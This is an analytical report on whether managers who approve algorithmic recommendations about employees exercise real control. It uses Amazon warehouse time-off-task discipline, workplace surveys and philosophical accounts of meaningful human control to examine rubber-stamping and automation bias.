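# Human oversight of algorithmic management: does a manager's approval without understanding amount to control?

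## How software recommendations about employees reach a manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do all or part of what managers do: instruct employees, monitor them and evaluate them. Researchers first studied it on platforms such as Uber, and it has since spread to warehouses, factories, shops, hospitals and banks. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that much of the software in these conventional workplaces does not make decisions by itself. It supplies information or a proposal, which a manager turns into a shift, a bonus or a warning. Employers often say that this manager is in charge, but whether that is true depends partly on what other people decided before the information or proposal reached the manager.

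*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), which reports an OECD survey of employers, divides the three functions of instruction, monitoring and evaluation into 15 uses. Software that instructs may allocate schedules or tasks, assign clients to employees or tell people how to do a job. Monitoring software may log working time, speed or location, and in some firms the tone of calls and emails or signs of fatigue. Evaluation covers targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards. None of these uses has to involve AI. A fixed rule that proposes a warning after 30 idle minutes also counts. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act covers only some of this software.

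In this report, a recommendation is a score, flag, ranking or proposed action that software gives a manager about an employee or applicant. A manager approves a recommendation by letting it take effect and overrides it by rejecting or changing it. Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without examining whether they are right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information suggests it is wrong. The two can look the same from the outside because the recommendation goes through either way, but a manager with automation bias may have examined the case carefully and still followed the software.

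### One productivity flag in a warehouse

This section uses Amazon's warehouses as its example because most research on algorithmic management outside platform work concerns warehouses, as Wood notes in *Algorithmic Management*, and Amazon's are the best documented. The account below combines documents from Amazon sites in the United States and Canada, written in different years, so no single warehouse necessarily followed every step.

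Amazon warehouse workers carry handheld scanners that record each package they handle, and the software stores the time of every scan. When the scans stop for long enough, often five minutes, the worker begins to accrue "time off task", according to Long, in *Amazon relaxes a warehouse rule, also will no longer test for pot*. The total includes bathroom visits, conversations with colleagues and wrong turns in the aisles, according to Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*. Amazon's software designers decided that a scan stands for work, and somebody at its head office decided how long a pause may last. An employer that buys its system from a vendor also gets the designers' choice, and may never learn that they made one. The manager sees how long a gap lasted, but the data do not show what happened in it.

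Next the software divides the number of items scanned by the hours in the shift to get a rate. In an invented example, a picker who handles 165 items an hour loses 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift to a broken scanner. She handles 1,210 items in the remaining time, which is about 151 an hour over the full shift. If the target is 160, she has missed it unless somebody enters the breakdown as an excuse. A slower picker with a working scanner could have the same rate.

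PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal documents in which Amazon sets the expected rate at the level that 75% of workers reach or exceed. Workers in the bottom 5% become eligible for corrective action, which starts with written warnings and can end in termination. If 2,000 people work in a building, 100 of them are in the bottom 5% however hard everyone works. If everyone speeds up by a tenth, the target also rises by a tenth and the same 100 are still at the bottom. A flag therefore shows a worker's rank, not whether the pace was reasonable, and the manager who receives it did not choose the cut-off. One worker told PressProgress that often only one or two people hit the target, which is hard to reconcile with a level that three quarters of staff are supposed to reach. Head office may have calculated it from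 a different period or group. Another worker called the target opaque.

The next step is a proposed warning. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes rules from a legal filing about JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. Under those rules, 30 minutes of time off task on one day in a rolling year could bring a written warning. The picker with the broken scanner is also over that limit. One fault in her equipment has now produced two marks against her, and a manager who reads them together could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

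This is the first point at which a manager has something to decide. Under Amazon's (2023) time-off-task guidance for JFK8, the area manager speaks with the worker and fills in a template. Human resources reviews the template and advises on the level of the warning, the manager drafts it, and human resources approves it. The warning must be delivered by the end of the worker's next scheduled shift. The conversation gives the picker a chance to mention her scanner, and the manager may remember the breakdown. But the guidance oddly gives final approval to a colleague who works from the template, although the manager understands the employee's case better. Both can ask only whether this worker had a good explanation for these minutes. The five-minute rule, the formula for the rate and the length of the disciplinary ladder are set elsewhere in the company.

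Once approved, the warning enters the employee's record and counts towards the next one. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a Staten Island worker, Bryson, whose 2018 write-up listed 22 errors, including a count of 19 products in a bin that held 20. Six such write-ups within a year would get him fired. Whoever handles the sixth sees the number of write-ups, and would have to reopen the five earlier cases to find out what each was for.

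### What happens if the manager does nothing

Software can relate to a manager in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the manager never opens the message.

Some software acts without a manager, as on many platforms where an algorithm assigns the next job. Other software acts unless a manager objects. It prepares a warning, for example, and sends it if nobody stops it in time. A third kind acts only after approval. A scheduling tool may propose next week's shifts, which remain a draft until a manager signs them off. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires something close to this for one decision. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, notes that a platform may not deactivate a worker's account without human intervention. A fourth kind only informs, such as a dashboard that displays performance figures and leaves the manager to initiate any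 warning.

De Micheli and colleagues distinguish three levels, in which AI assists, augments or automates management. Their middle level includes both systems where a manager can intervene and systems where a manager must give final approval. These are worth separating because they have opposite results when the manager does nothing. If the software needs approval, a manager who is ill or overloaded delays a warning to an employee. If it needs only the absence of an objection, the warning goes out, and the file may look the same as if someone had considered the case. But if the manager approves everything, an approval requirement only slightly delays the results employees would get from software acting alone.

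One system can also combine several of these arrangements, and an employer may describe the whole system by the part with the most human involvement. The argument over Amazon's Baltimore warehouse was roughly about this.

### The Baltimore letter

On 4 September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. A worker dismissed from the Baltimore warehouse had complained that the company was punishing legally protected activity. The lawyer replied that the reason was productivity, and that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) published the letter's contents in The Verge on 25 April 2019, in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for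 'productivity'*. The NZ Herald quoted the rule that the system generated a termination notice after two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total within a rolling twelve months. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that the warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of its workforce, between August 2017 and September 2018.

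Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone through an automatic system. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* recounts that the company told reporters its lawyer's statements were in error and that it was correcting the record with the labour board. Technical.ly reported that Amazon also said supervisors could override the process. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 people had left the Baltimore site for productivity-related reasons, and added that terminations there and across North America had fallen over two years. The worker withdrew the complaint, which left the conflict between the lawyer's account and Amazon's unresolved.

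The lawyer's account and Amazon's are closer than the headlines suggested. The lawyer described managers who went round each day to ask about absences and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. So on her account, the software issued warnings unless a manager objected, but dismissed people on its own once the warnings added up. Amazon said in its correction that supervisors could override dismissals too. But a power to override does not require anybody to examine the case before the notice goes out, and supervisors could have used it constantly that year or hardly ever without contradicting Amazon's denial. To know which happened, we would need the number of termination notices that supervisors stopped, not just the 300 dismissals.

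Later documents show how many disciplinary notices such a system can generate. Amazon issued more than 13,000 in the year to April 2020 at its Staten Island warehouse, which had about 5,300 employees, Reuters found. That is around 36 a day. In June 2021 Amazon announced that it would average its time-off-task metric over a longer period, Long reported. A month earlier, a state regulator had linked high injury rates at the company's facilities to the pace of work. The change helps the picker with the broken scanner, because 40 bad minutes count for less when the software averages them over more shifts. It helps much less when a worker has a recurring reason for long pauses.

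### How common the software is

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives the highest figures. It draws on a June to August 2024 survey of mid-level managers at just over 6,000 firms with at least 20 employees. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one of the 15 uses, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The number of uses per firm differs even more. Over three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more, while European firms typically had three to five and most Japanese adopters had one. Software that sanctions poor performance, as in the warehouse example, is among the less common types. Across all six countries, 14% of firms use it, and 23% use software that rewards good performance.

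Of the managers who use these tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, and they credited better information, more speed and more autonomy. However, 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the tools' logic. The 60% reflects managers' opinions of their own work, and the survey did not check any decision against the facts. A manager who approved every recommendation within seconds would truthfully report faster decisions. Self-reporting may also make the 27% too low, since managers who never ask why the software flagged someone are less likely to notice that they can't explain it.

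Other surveys from the same year give very different numbers for Europe. De Micheli and colleagues compared four of them.

| Survey (2024) | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD employer survey | Mid-level managers, firms with 20 or more employees | Any of 15 uses of software that partly or fully automates managers' tasks | 79% of firms in four EU countries |
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | The person who knows most about health and safety, workplaces with five or more employees | Machines, systems or computers that allocate work or monitor performance | 14.5% of firms in the EU |
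| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | A computer program that monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets working hours | 42.3% of workers in the EU |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Digital tools for any of six functions, from hiring to safety | 51.3% of workers in the EU |

The two employer surveys probably differ mostly because of their wording. In Germany, the share of firms using such systems is 78% in the OECD survey and 16.5% in the other, and the OECD attributes its high rates to its broad definition. Company size helps explain how 14.5% of firms and 42.3% of workers can both be right. In the survey that found 14.5%, 28% of large companies used such systems, compared with 13% of the smallest, which are numerous. A company with 5,000 employees counts once in a tally of firms and 5,000 times in a tally of workers. The surveys of workers also disagree about particular countries.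 Denmark ranks first in the European Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1%, but falls below the EU average in the Eurobarometer.

The 42.3% falls under a stricter count, probably because it includes people who feel the software's influence only slightly. Eurofound's *A new world of work* uses the same interviews but counts only workers who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". By that count, a program monitors the performance of 17%, allocates tasks to 16% and determines the working hours of 10%. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) excludes the self-employed and reports 19%, 18% and 10%. A separate survey for the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found automatic schedules among 24% of workers and automatic task allocation among 21%. American workers also report less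 algorithmic management than American managers do. In a survey of nearly 1,300 workers by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), more than two thirds described automated monitoring and about a third described automated management of their tasks or schedules.

Most of these figures count software and don't show which of the four arrangements the employer has chosen. A study for the European Commission comes closer, estimating that a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make, according to Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*. Eurofound found that 26% of workers have some part of their work decided by a program. Only a little over half of them, 15% of all workers, said that there was a clear procedure for disputing the result.

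## What control over a recommendation requires

The picker with the broken scanner may avoid a warning if her manager has the power to stop it. But he does not control the warning unless he can also recognise that it is wrong. Accounts of control differ on what else he needs and whether the person in control has to be the manager.

The question first arose over weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that autonomous weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and also applied it to self-driving cars. They begin by noting that a person can be present and able to affect part of a process without controlling it. Somebody else may have fixed the more important parts, or the person may have too little information or too few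 options, like an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on. A manager whose screen shows only a name, a number of minutes and an approve button is in much the same position.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons against the action. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail the second condition, staying indoors despite seeing an excellent reason to go out and help someone in the street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines and other people.

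Their first condition, tracking, is that the people and software together must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. By contrast, researchers found that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was right as long as the wolves stood in snow, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

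Time off task can go wrong in the same way. The reason for a warning is that the worker wasted time, but the scans do not show what happened in a gap, so the software alone does not track that reason. The software and the manager together can track it if he finds out about the scanner and the warning then stops.

Tracking does not require perfect reliability, and the reasons tracked may be those of designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the person at the screen. The reasons may also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the attack, which is why she is culpable. Likewise, an employer that sets a target in order to shed the slowest 5% of staff every year, and does shed them, controls those dismissals, though they may still be unfair.

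The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the important decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody meets the condition. The same could easily happen in a workplace. The vendor's engineers know that their software counts equipment faults as idle time, but expect managers to sort it out. The manager knows that he will have to answer for the warning, but believes the recorded idle time is accurate.

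Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply the theory to an invented hiring system. Candidates record answers to set questions. Software trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews scores the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. The employer sets a pass mark, the software lists the candidates who reach it, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's authority should not exceed their ability to control the system, and that their responsibility should not exceed their authority. A manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the list already has all the authority the decision needs, so more would not help. The manager lacks the ability to control the system. The employer can raise or lower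 the pass mark, but that changes how many candidates get through without showing whether they are the right ones.

### What the person who approves must have

Someone other than the manager could satisfy tracing, so we learn little from the theory about him in particular. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the overseer. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person does this effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

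Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If human resources reinstates every warning that a manager overrides, his override is a pseudo-option. If an override takes him half an hour of paperwork, the option is real but unattractive, and he will probably use it less. A lack of options may also affect how much people think they know. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This does not show that they knew less, but a manager who thinks his answer changes nothing has little reason to ask about the scanner.

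Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to see when and how to step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only with the means to act and the ability to recognise when action is needed.

Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A manager clearing a queue of near-identical flags at the end of a night shift may have the same trouble. But acting quickly doesn't prove a lack of self-control. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who hits the stop button just before a robot injures a colleague has made a real decision.

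Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues mention a human resources manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring but also invite only the best-looking candidates. An area manager would face a similar conflict if his appraisal depended on how many packages his shift handled.

Sterz and colleagues take moral responsibility to consist of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and they say an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. Control over a decision therefore seems to need only the first three. In one of their examples, a racist who oversees university admissions deliberately overrides the software when it ranks people of colour highly. He is a terrible overseer, but he plainly controls the outcome. These conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

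### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for a system in which these conditions fail but the person stays. Such a system is fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the result.

One of Wagner's cases is the police officer who searches air passengers picked out by software from booking records and social media data. In theory the officer may ignore the software, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use each search, whatever it finds, to test and adjust the system. His evidence includes conversations with people familiar with the work, so it is suggestive at best. The short time available for such decisions also supports his view, since an EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Another case is the Facebook moderator, who often has only a few seconds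 for each item that users or algorithms have flagged.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to a manager who approves disciplinary warnings.

| Criterion | What would suggest quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The manager has seconds for each warning |
| Qualification | Nobody has taught him how to assess one |
| Liability | He bears most of the blame if a warning is wrong |
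| Support | He gets no help with a demanding or distressing task |
| Adaptation | He has to work around the software's categories and deadlines |
| Information | He sees the idle minutes but not the equipment fault log |
| Agency | He cannot change the result, or hardly ever does |

Two of these criteria, liability and agency, are weaker than they look. Surgeons bear heavy liability and have a great deal of control, so liability is a warning sign only for somebody who can do little about the result. Employers and regulators could measure agency most easily, because software can log every override. But if 98% of the recommendations are right, a careful manager will approve about 98% of them, just as a careless one might. The number of overrides is informative only with a separate test of whether the manager rejects the wrong recommendations.

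### What the manager has to understand

An employer that says its managers understand the software's recommendations could mean any of four things. A manager may understand the employee's case, such as what happened during the picker's 40 minutes without a scan. He may understand what the output means, for example that a place in the bottom 5% is a rank and not a measure of effort. He may understand where the system makes mistakes, such as its tendency to flag people whose equipment has failed. Or he may understand how the system produces its output, whether by a simple formula or by the millions of numerical weights in a machine-learning model.

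A manager can control a recommendation without understanding the software's inner workings. A manager who knows exactly how the software calculates the picker's rate can still approve a warning that she does not deserve. A colleague who saw her scanner fail knows that the warning is wrong without having heard of the formula. Knowing the inner workings helps when it reveals something relevant to the decision, for instance that the software divides by the length of the whole shift, so that any breakdown lowers the rate. An approximate explanation is often enough for this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that simplified explanations can help clinicians use a system well even though they do not reproduce its reasoning.

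The manager needs to understand what the output means, because otherwise he does not know what to check. If he mistakes a rank for a measure of effort, he may study a picker's shift carefully and still approve a warning that the facts do not support. He also needs to understand the case, or at least the facts that determine whether the recommendation is right. Knowing that broken scanners cause false flags does not help him if he cannot find out whether the picker's scanner broke.

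A manager who has time to ask only two questions about a recommendation needs to know where the system tends to make mistakes, so that he can choose which two to ask. With unlimited time, he could instead investigate every case from the beginning. He depends on this knowledge even more when there is little to investigate. If software predicts that an employee will resign within six months, nobody can check the prediction today. The manager can consider what he knows about her, but to judge how far to trust the prediction, he needs to know how often earlier ones failed and for which kinds of employee. If nobody kept a record, he cannot find this out by examining the new prediction more carefully.

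To control a recommendation, a manager always needs to understand what the output means and know the relevant facts of the case. In most workplaces, the manager also needs to understand where the system makes mistakes.

### The argument

These pieces combine into an argument that approval without such understanding is not control:

1. A manager controls a decision only if he would have decided differently had the reasons for it been relevantly different.
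2. A manager who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones would approve either.
3. His approval therefore does not depend on whether there are good reasons for the decision.
4. So his approval is not control over the decision by him.

The first premise applies the tracking condition to one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended a broader condition, in which the reasons of anyone in the chain count. The second premise needs a small qualification, because a manager who cannot tell the difference might still reject a recommendation now and then, perhaps to look diligent. His decisions would then vary, but not with the reasons, so the conclusion stands.

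The premise about reasons concerns how the manager decides, not how things turn out. Fischer and Ravizza imagine different situations to find out how the actual process works. Suppose a manager approves 50 warnings unread and all 50 happen to be justified. He controlled none of them, because he would have approved an unjustified one too. Another manager checks 50 warnings, finds them all justified and approves them. He had control, although the log of approvals looks the same for both.

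The manager could have asked the picker, who was ten metres away, but he did not. Because he could have exercised control, he is responsible for the approval in a way that a manager with no means of finding out is not. The definition given by Sterz and colleagues depends on what a person can do, so he meets its conditions for responsibility. Both managers are rubber-stamping, but the remedies differ. The one who could have asked needs a reason to ask, whereas the other needs the employer to change the job or the information that comes with it.

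### Objections

People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it would be odd to conclude that they had no control over the treatment. Ferreira gives the general form of this objection in *Inscrutable processes*, where he distinguishes knowing conformity, in which people follow guidance and know what justifies it, from mere conformity, in which they only do as they are told. A child who keeps away from the stove because her parents said so avoids a burn as surely as one who knows about heat. Ferreira thinks mere conformity is often valuable because it lets people divide the work of deliberating and achieve more together than they could alone. A court does something similar when it accepts another court's finding because it lacks the expertise to judge the matter.

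The aspirin example shows only that people can use a remedy without understanding how it works, which is consistent with the argument. Those doctors knew what the drug was for and could observe the patient. The child is a better test because she understands nothing about the stove, yet she is right to obey her parents. She would obey just as readily if the stove were cold, so her parents have the control. Relying on a source can therefore be reasonable without giving a person control over it.

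Ferreira also assumes, for the sake of discussion, that the process achieves what people use it for, which an employer would have to establish. A system that is accurate for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. One medical model ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. That was true because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but using the ranking to decide who could go without that care would have been disastrous. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends accepting AI advice by default only after the system has proved reliable, with a person ready to override it when evidence suggests an error or a case outside its domain. That person must know enough about the case and about where the system errs to recognise such evidence. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the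 arguments, takes a similar middle position on medical AI. It discourages black-box systems that act autonomously, but not every medical system that lacks an explanation.

Another objection is that a veto has value even if nobody uses it. This is true, since a manager who cannot judge borderline cases would still stop a warning to someone who was in hospital on the day in question. But he can stop it because he can tell that such a warning is wrong. He therefore controls only the absurd cases, which fits the view that control comes in degrees. A veto may also go unused because every recommendation was right, and the manager who checked 50 justified warnings still had control.

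The veto may have uses besides catching errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies two. A human being can answer for the decision and can bring empathy to it. The paper's example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of an undiagnosed condition or of siblings to care for at home. This benefit depends on finding out about the student's case, and a manager who approves recommendations without checking them lacks that kind of knowledge. Naming a person who answers for the decision makes it easy to assign blame, but on the account of Sterz and colleagues, that person is not morally responsible for what they could neither know nor change.

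The veto is most useful when the employee can trigger it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on the operator, and should also ask whether the person judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. If the picker can get her manager to reopen the warning and listen, he learns about the scanner and gains control he did not have when he approved the warning. This is a good reason to keep the veto, though it does not make his original approval a review.

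A third objection is that managers often cannot explain their own decisions. A supervisor who warns somebody on a hunch may invent the justification afterwards, so it can seem unfair to ask more of software than of him. But on this argument, control depends on whether the decision responds to reasons, not on whether anyone can explain it, and a manager's unexplained judgement may respond to reasons quite well. He may notice that the picker looks exhausted, or change his mind when she mentions the scanner. He may also respond to bad reasons and warn the people he dislikes, in which case he controls the warnings and abuses that control. The objection does show that employees are not always worse off when a manager loses control, since they may prefer accurate software to a spiteful supervisor. But that is an argument about who decides better, and an employer persuaded by it should say that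 the software decides.

The strongest objection is that control may lie with the firm rather than the manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance. They discuss a proposal that a weapon could remain under control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, if commanders had followed proper procedures when deploying it, but they doubt that existing procedures guarantee that commanders know a weapon's limits. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody monitors results over many cases and redesigns the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. An employer could do all its serious checking at the systemic level. Amazon's 2021 change to its time-off-task metric, for instance, altered the outcome for many workers without any manager overriding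 anything.

This objection is right, so the argument's conclusion applies only to the manager. A firm that has tested what its flags mean, follows up on their errors and adjusts its thresholds can control its disciplinary system even if its managers approve everything. But nobody is in control if the vendor leaves the checking to the employer, head office leaves it to the managers, and the managers trust the software because they assume head office tested it.

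Even a firm that reviews its system's results has more control over the rule than over individual cases. Head office can discover that hundreds of warnings followed scanner faults and change the rule for next month. But it cannot respond to a fault in one picker's scanner on one afternoon unless the data record it or somebody at the site reports it. When relevant facts never reach the database, the manager is often the only person who could bring them into the decision.

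## Why managers approve without checking

The picker's manager would need a minute or two to ask about her 40 idle minutes. One manager who does not ask may be careless, but if most managers in a company do not ask, the cause is more likely how the company has arranged their work and what they lose by disagreeing with the software.

### Attention

Psychologists studied this problem among pilots and other people who supervise automatic equipment long before it reached warehouses. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains it mainly by attention. People doing several tasks at once give least attention to the one a machine appears to be handling. According to the summary of the review in *Computer Says No* (2021), they neither question wrong advice nor look for further information. An area manager on a busy shift is in a similar position.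 While he deals with a jammed conveyor and two absent packers, he receives a flag with the minutes already counted and a warning already proposed. He may approve the warning without considering whether the picker deserves it.

Experience does not reliably stop people from approving automated recommendations without checking them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a 1999 finding that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. A crew can often compare two instruments within seconds, but the manager may have to cross the building to find the picker, so he has more reason to skip the check.

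A manager who does look at the case may still read it differently because he has seen the flag. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* cites studies of risk scores in which the software's output changed how people weighed the other evidence and how confident they felt. A manager who knows that the software has proposed a warning may hear "my scanner broke" as an excuse.

Distance from the employee probably makes this worse. *Computer Says No* suggests that decision-makers may examine recommendations more thoroughly when they have direct contact with the people affected. The human resources colleague who approves the picker's warning from a template has no contact with the picker. Software may also distance managers from employees they do meet. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* warns that managers who consult generative AI about working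 conditions may become more psychologically distant from the employees involved.

### Volume

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest arrangement and "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". In a hypothetical shop with 80 employees who each work five shifts a week, scheduling software proposes 400 shifts a week. A manager who spent two minutes on each would need more than 13 hours. If he has one hour, he can spend nine seconds on each.

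Some evidence from real businesses comes from hotels, where software recommends room prices and a manager sets them. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a University of Salzburg summary of research by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, reports that managers had difficulty adjusting prices because of the volume of recommendations. Workers, unlike room prices, can complain or explain themselves, but a manager faces a similar problem when software proposes hundreds of shifts.

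Volume is a weaker explanation for unchecked warnings. Amazon's Staten Island warehouse issued roughly 36 disciplinary notices a day. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 12 hours, which is too much for one person but easy for 36 area managers who handle one case each. The load is heavy only if all the notices pass through a small human resources office, as they might under the site's guidance.

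Employers often buy algorithmic management software to relieve managers who are short of time, but it can have the opposite effect. ESMT Berlin (2023) reports research by Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, who concluded that machine predictions add most to people's mental workload when they are under time pressure or doing several things at once. The manager has to weigh the recommendation as well as the case itself. An overloaded manager can avoid that effort by overriding everything or approving everything, and approving usually takes less explaining.

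### Missing information

The picker's manager may have no evidence against the warning. If his screen shows 40 idle minutes and a proposed warning, but not the equipment fault log, he could approve the warning even if he paid full attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what reviewers should have when they decide: the software's confidence in its output, the factors behind it and its known limits. Many managers lack at least the factors, judging by the 27% in the OECD's survey who could not follow their tools' logic.

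The missing information usually exists somewhere, and the manager could get it by phoning a technician or asking for access to the maintenance records. But he first needs a reason to suspect a fault, and the missing information would have given him that reason.

He also seldom learns how his earlier approvals turned out. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that the context in which someone supervises a machine can prevent them from ever learning whether it decides better than they do. Employees who have no clear way to dispute a warning, or who fear that a dispute will annoy their manager, keep quiet even when the warning is wrong. A manager who has approved 200 warnings and heard three complaints may therefore reasonably conclude that the software is nearly always right, even if it isn't.

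### A system that head office chose

Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that employers usually buy these systems from vendors, at high cost and with uncertain returns. They argue that the software can give management as a whole more power while giving individual managers less. Head office decides where to use it and how far to act on its output. An area manager who receives a flag therefore has reason to think that people with more data and more authority have already judged the system good enough. That inference is often sensible, but it doesn't hold if head office was relying on him to find the errors.

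Managers probably defer most when a recommendation looks like a measurement. *Computer Says No* describes a study in which participants judged an algorithm's decisions about mechanical tasks to be as fair as a human manager's. They assumed that the algorithm was unbiased and applied the same rules to every worker, but they trusted human managers more to hire people and evaluate their performance. "Forty minutes off task" sounds like a reading from a clock. If the software had instead labelled the picker unmotivated, her manager might have been quicker to object.

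Some managers also face open pressure to show that the company's software works. Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months, starting in spring 2025, for *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*. They said that in a weak job market they accepted more work and complained less. Some pretended that an AI tool had written an error-free draft when it had failed to produce anything coherent. She adds that senior leaders can track how actively their teams use AI. A manager who hides a tool's failures to protect his job is unlikely to tell those leaders that its warnings are wrong.

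Interviews like these can show what the pressure consists of and how managers explain their behaviour, but not how common it is. Enriquez does not say how many of the 50 described each experience, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk to her. Most of her article also concerns AI tools in general, so extending her findings about feigned drafts to unexamined warnings is an inference.

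### Penalties for overriding

Enriquez gives an example from her earlier research of the penalty for disobeying software. In 2019 an Amazon driver received a delivery route with no way in and no way out. He asked colleagues whether to ignore it and get an automatic citation on his file, or drive in circles for five hours. A manager who overrides a proposed warning risks something milder, such as an extra form, a question from his own boss or a lower bonus.

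An experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, tested whether people impose such penalties when they should not. Workplace Journal reported it in *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (January 2025). Some participants did a simple diagnostic task in which they had relevant knowledge of their own and could follow an algorithm's recommendation or depart from it. Others evaluated those decisions and set the bonuses. According to the press release on ResponseSource, the researchers varied whether evaluators saw all the recommendations, only one, or none.

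*Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2024), the abstract of a seminar Kremer gave on the research, reports that evaluators paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the recommendation, even when this led to a better decision. The evaluators did so despite knowing that such departures tended to be in their own interest. As a result, the decision-makers made too little use of what they knew. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that a penalty was especially likely when the departure turned out badly.

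According to the researchers, evaluators press people to follow the software but may still blame them if things go wrong. On this account, following the recommendation is a way to avoid blame, whether or not it improves the decision. The public accounts give neither the number of participants nor the size of the bonus cut, so they support the direction of the effect but not its strength. The press release says the results show over-reliance "in many organisations", which a laboratory experiment cannot establish.

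Other research makes it plausible that following a recommendation shields managers from blame. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a harmful decision to a machine than to a person. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy note in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024) that public officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have reason to follow, apart from any information it contains.

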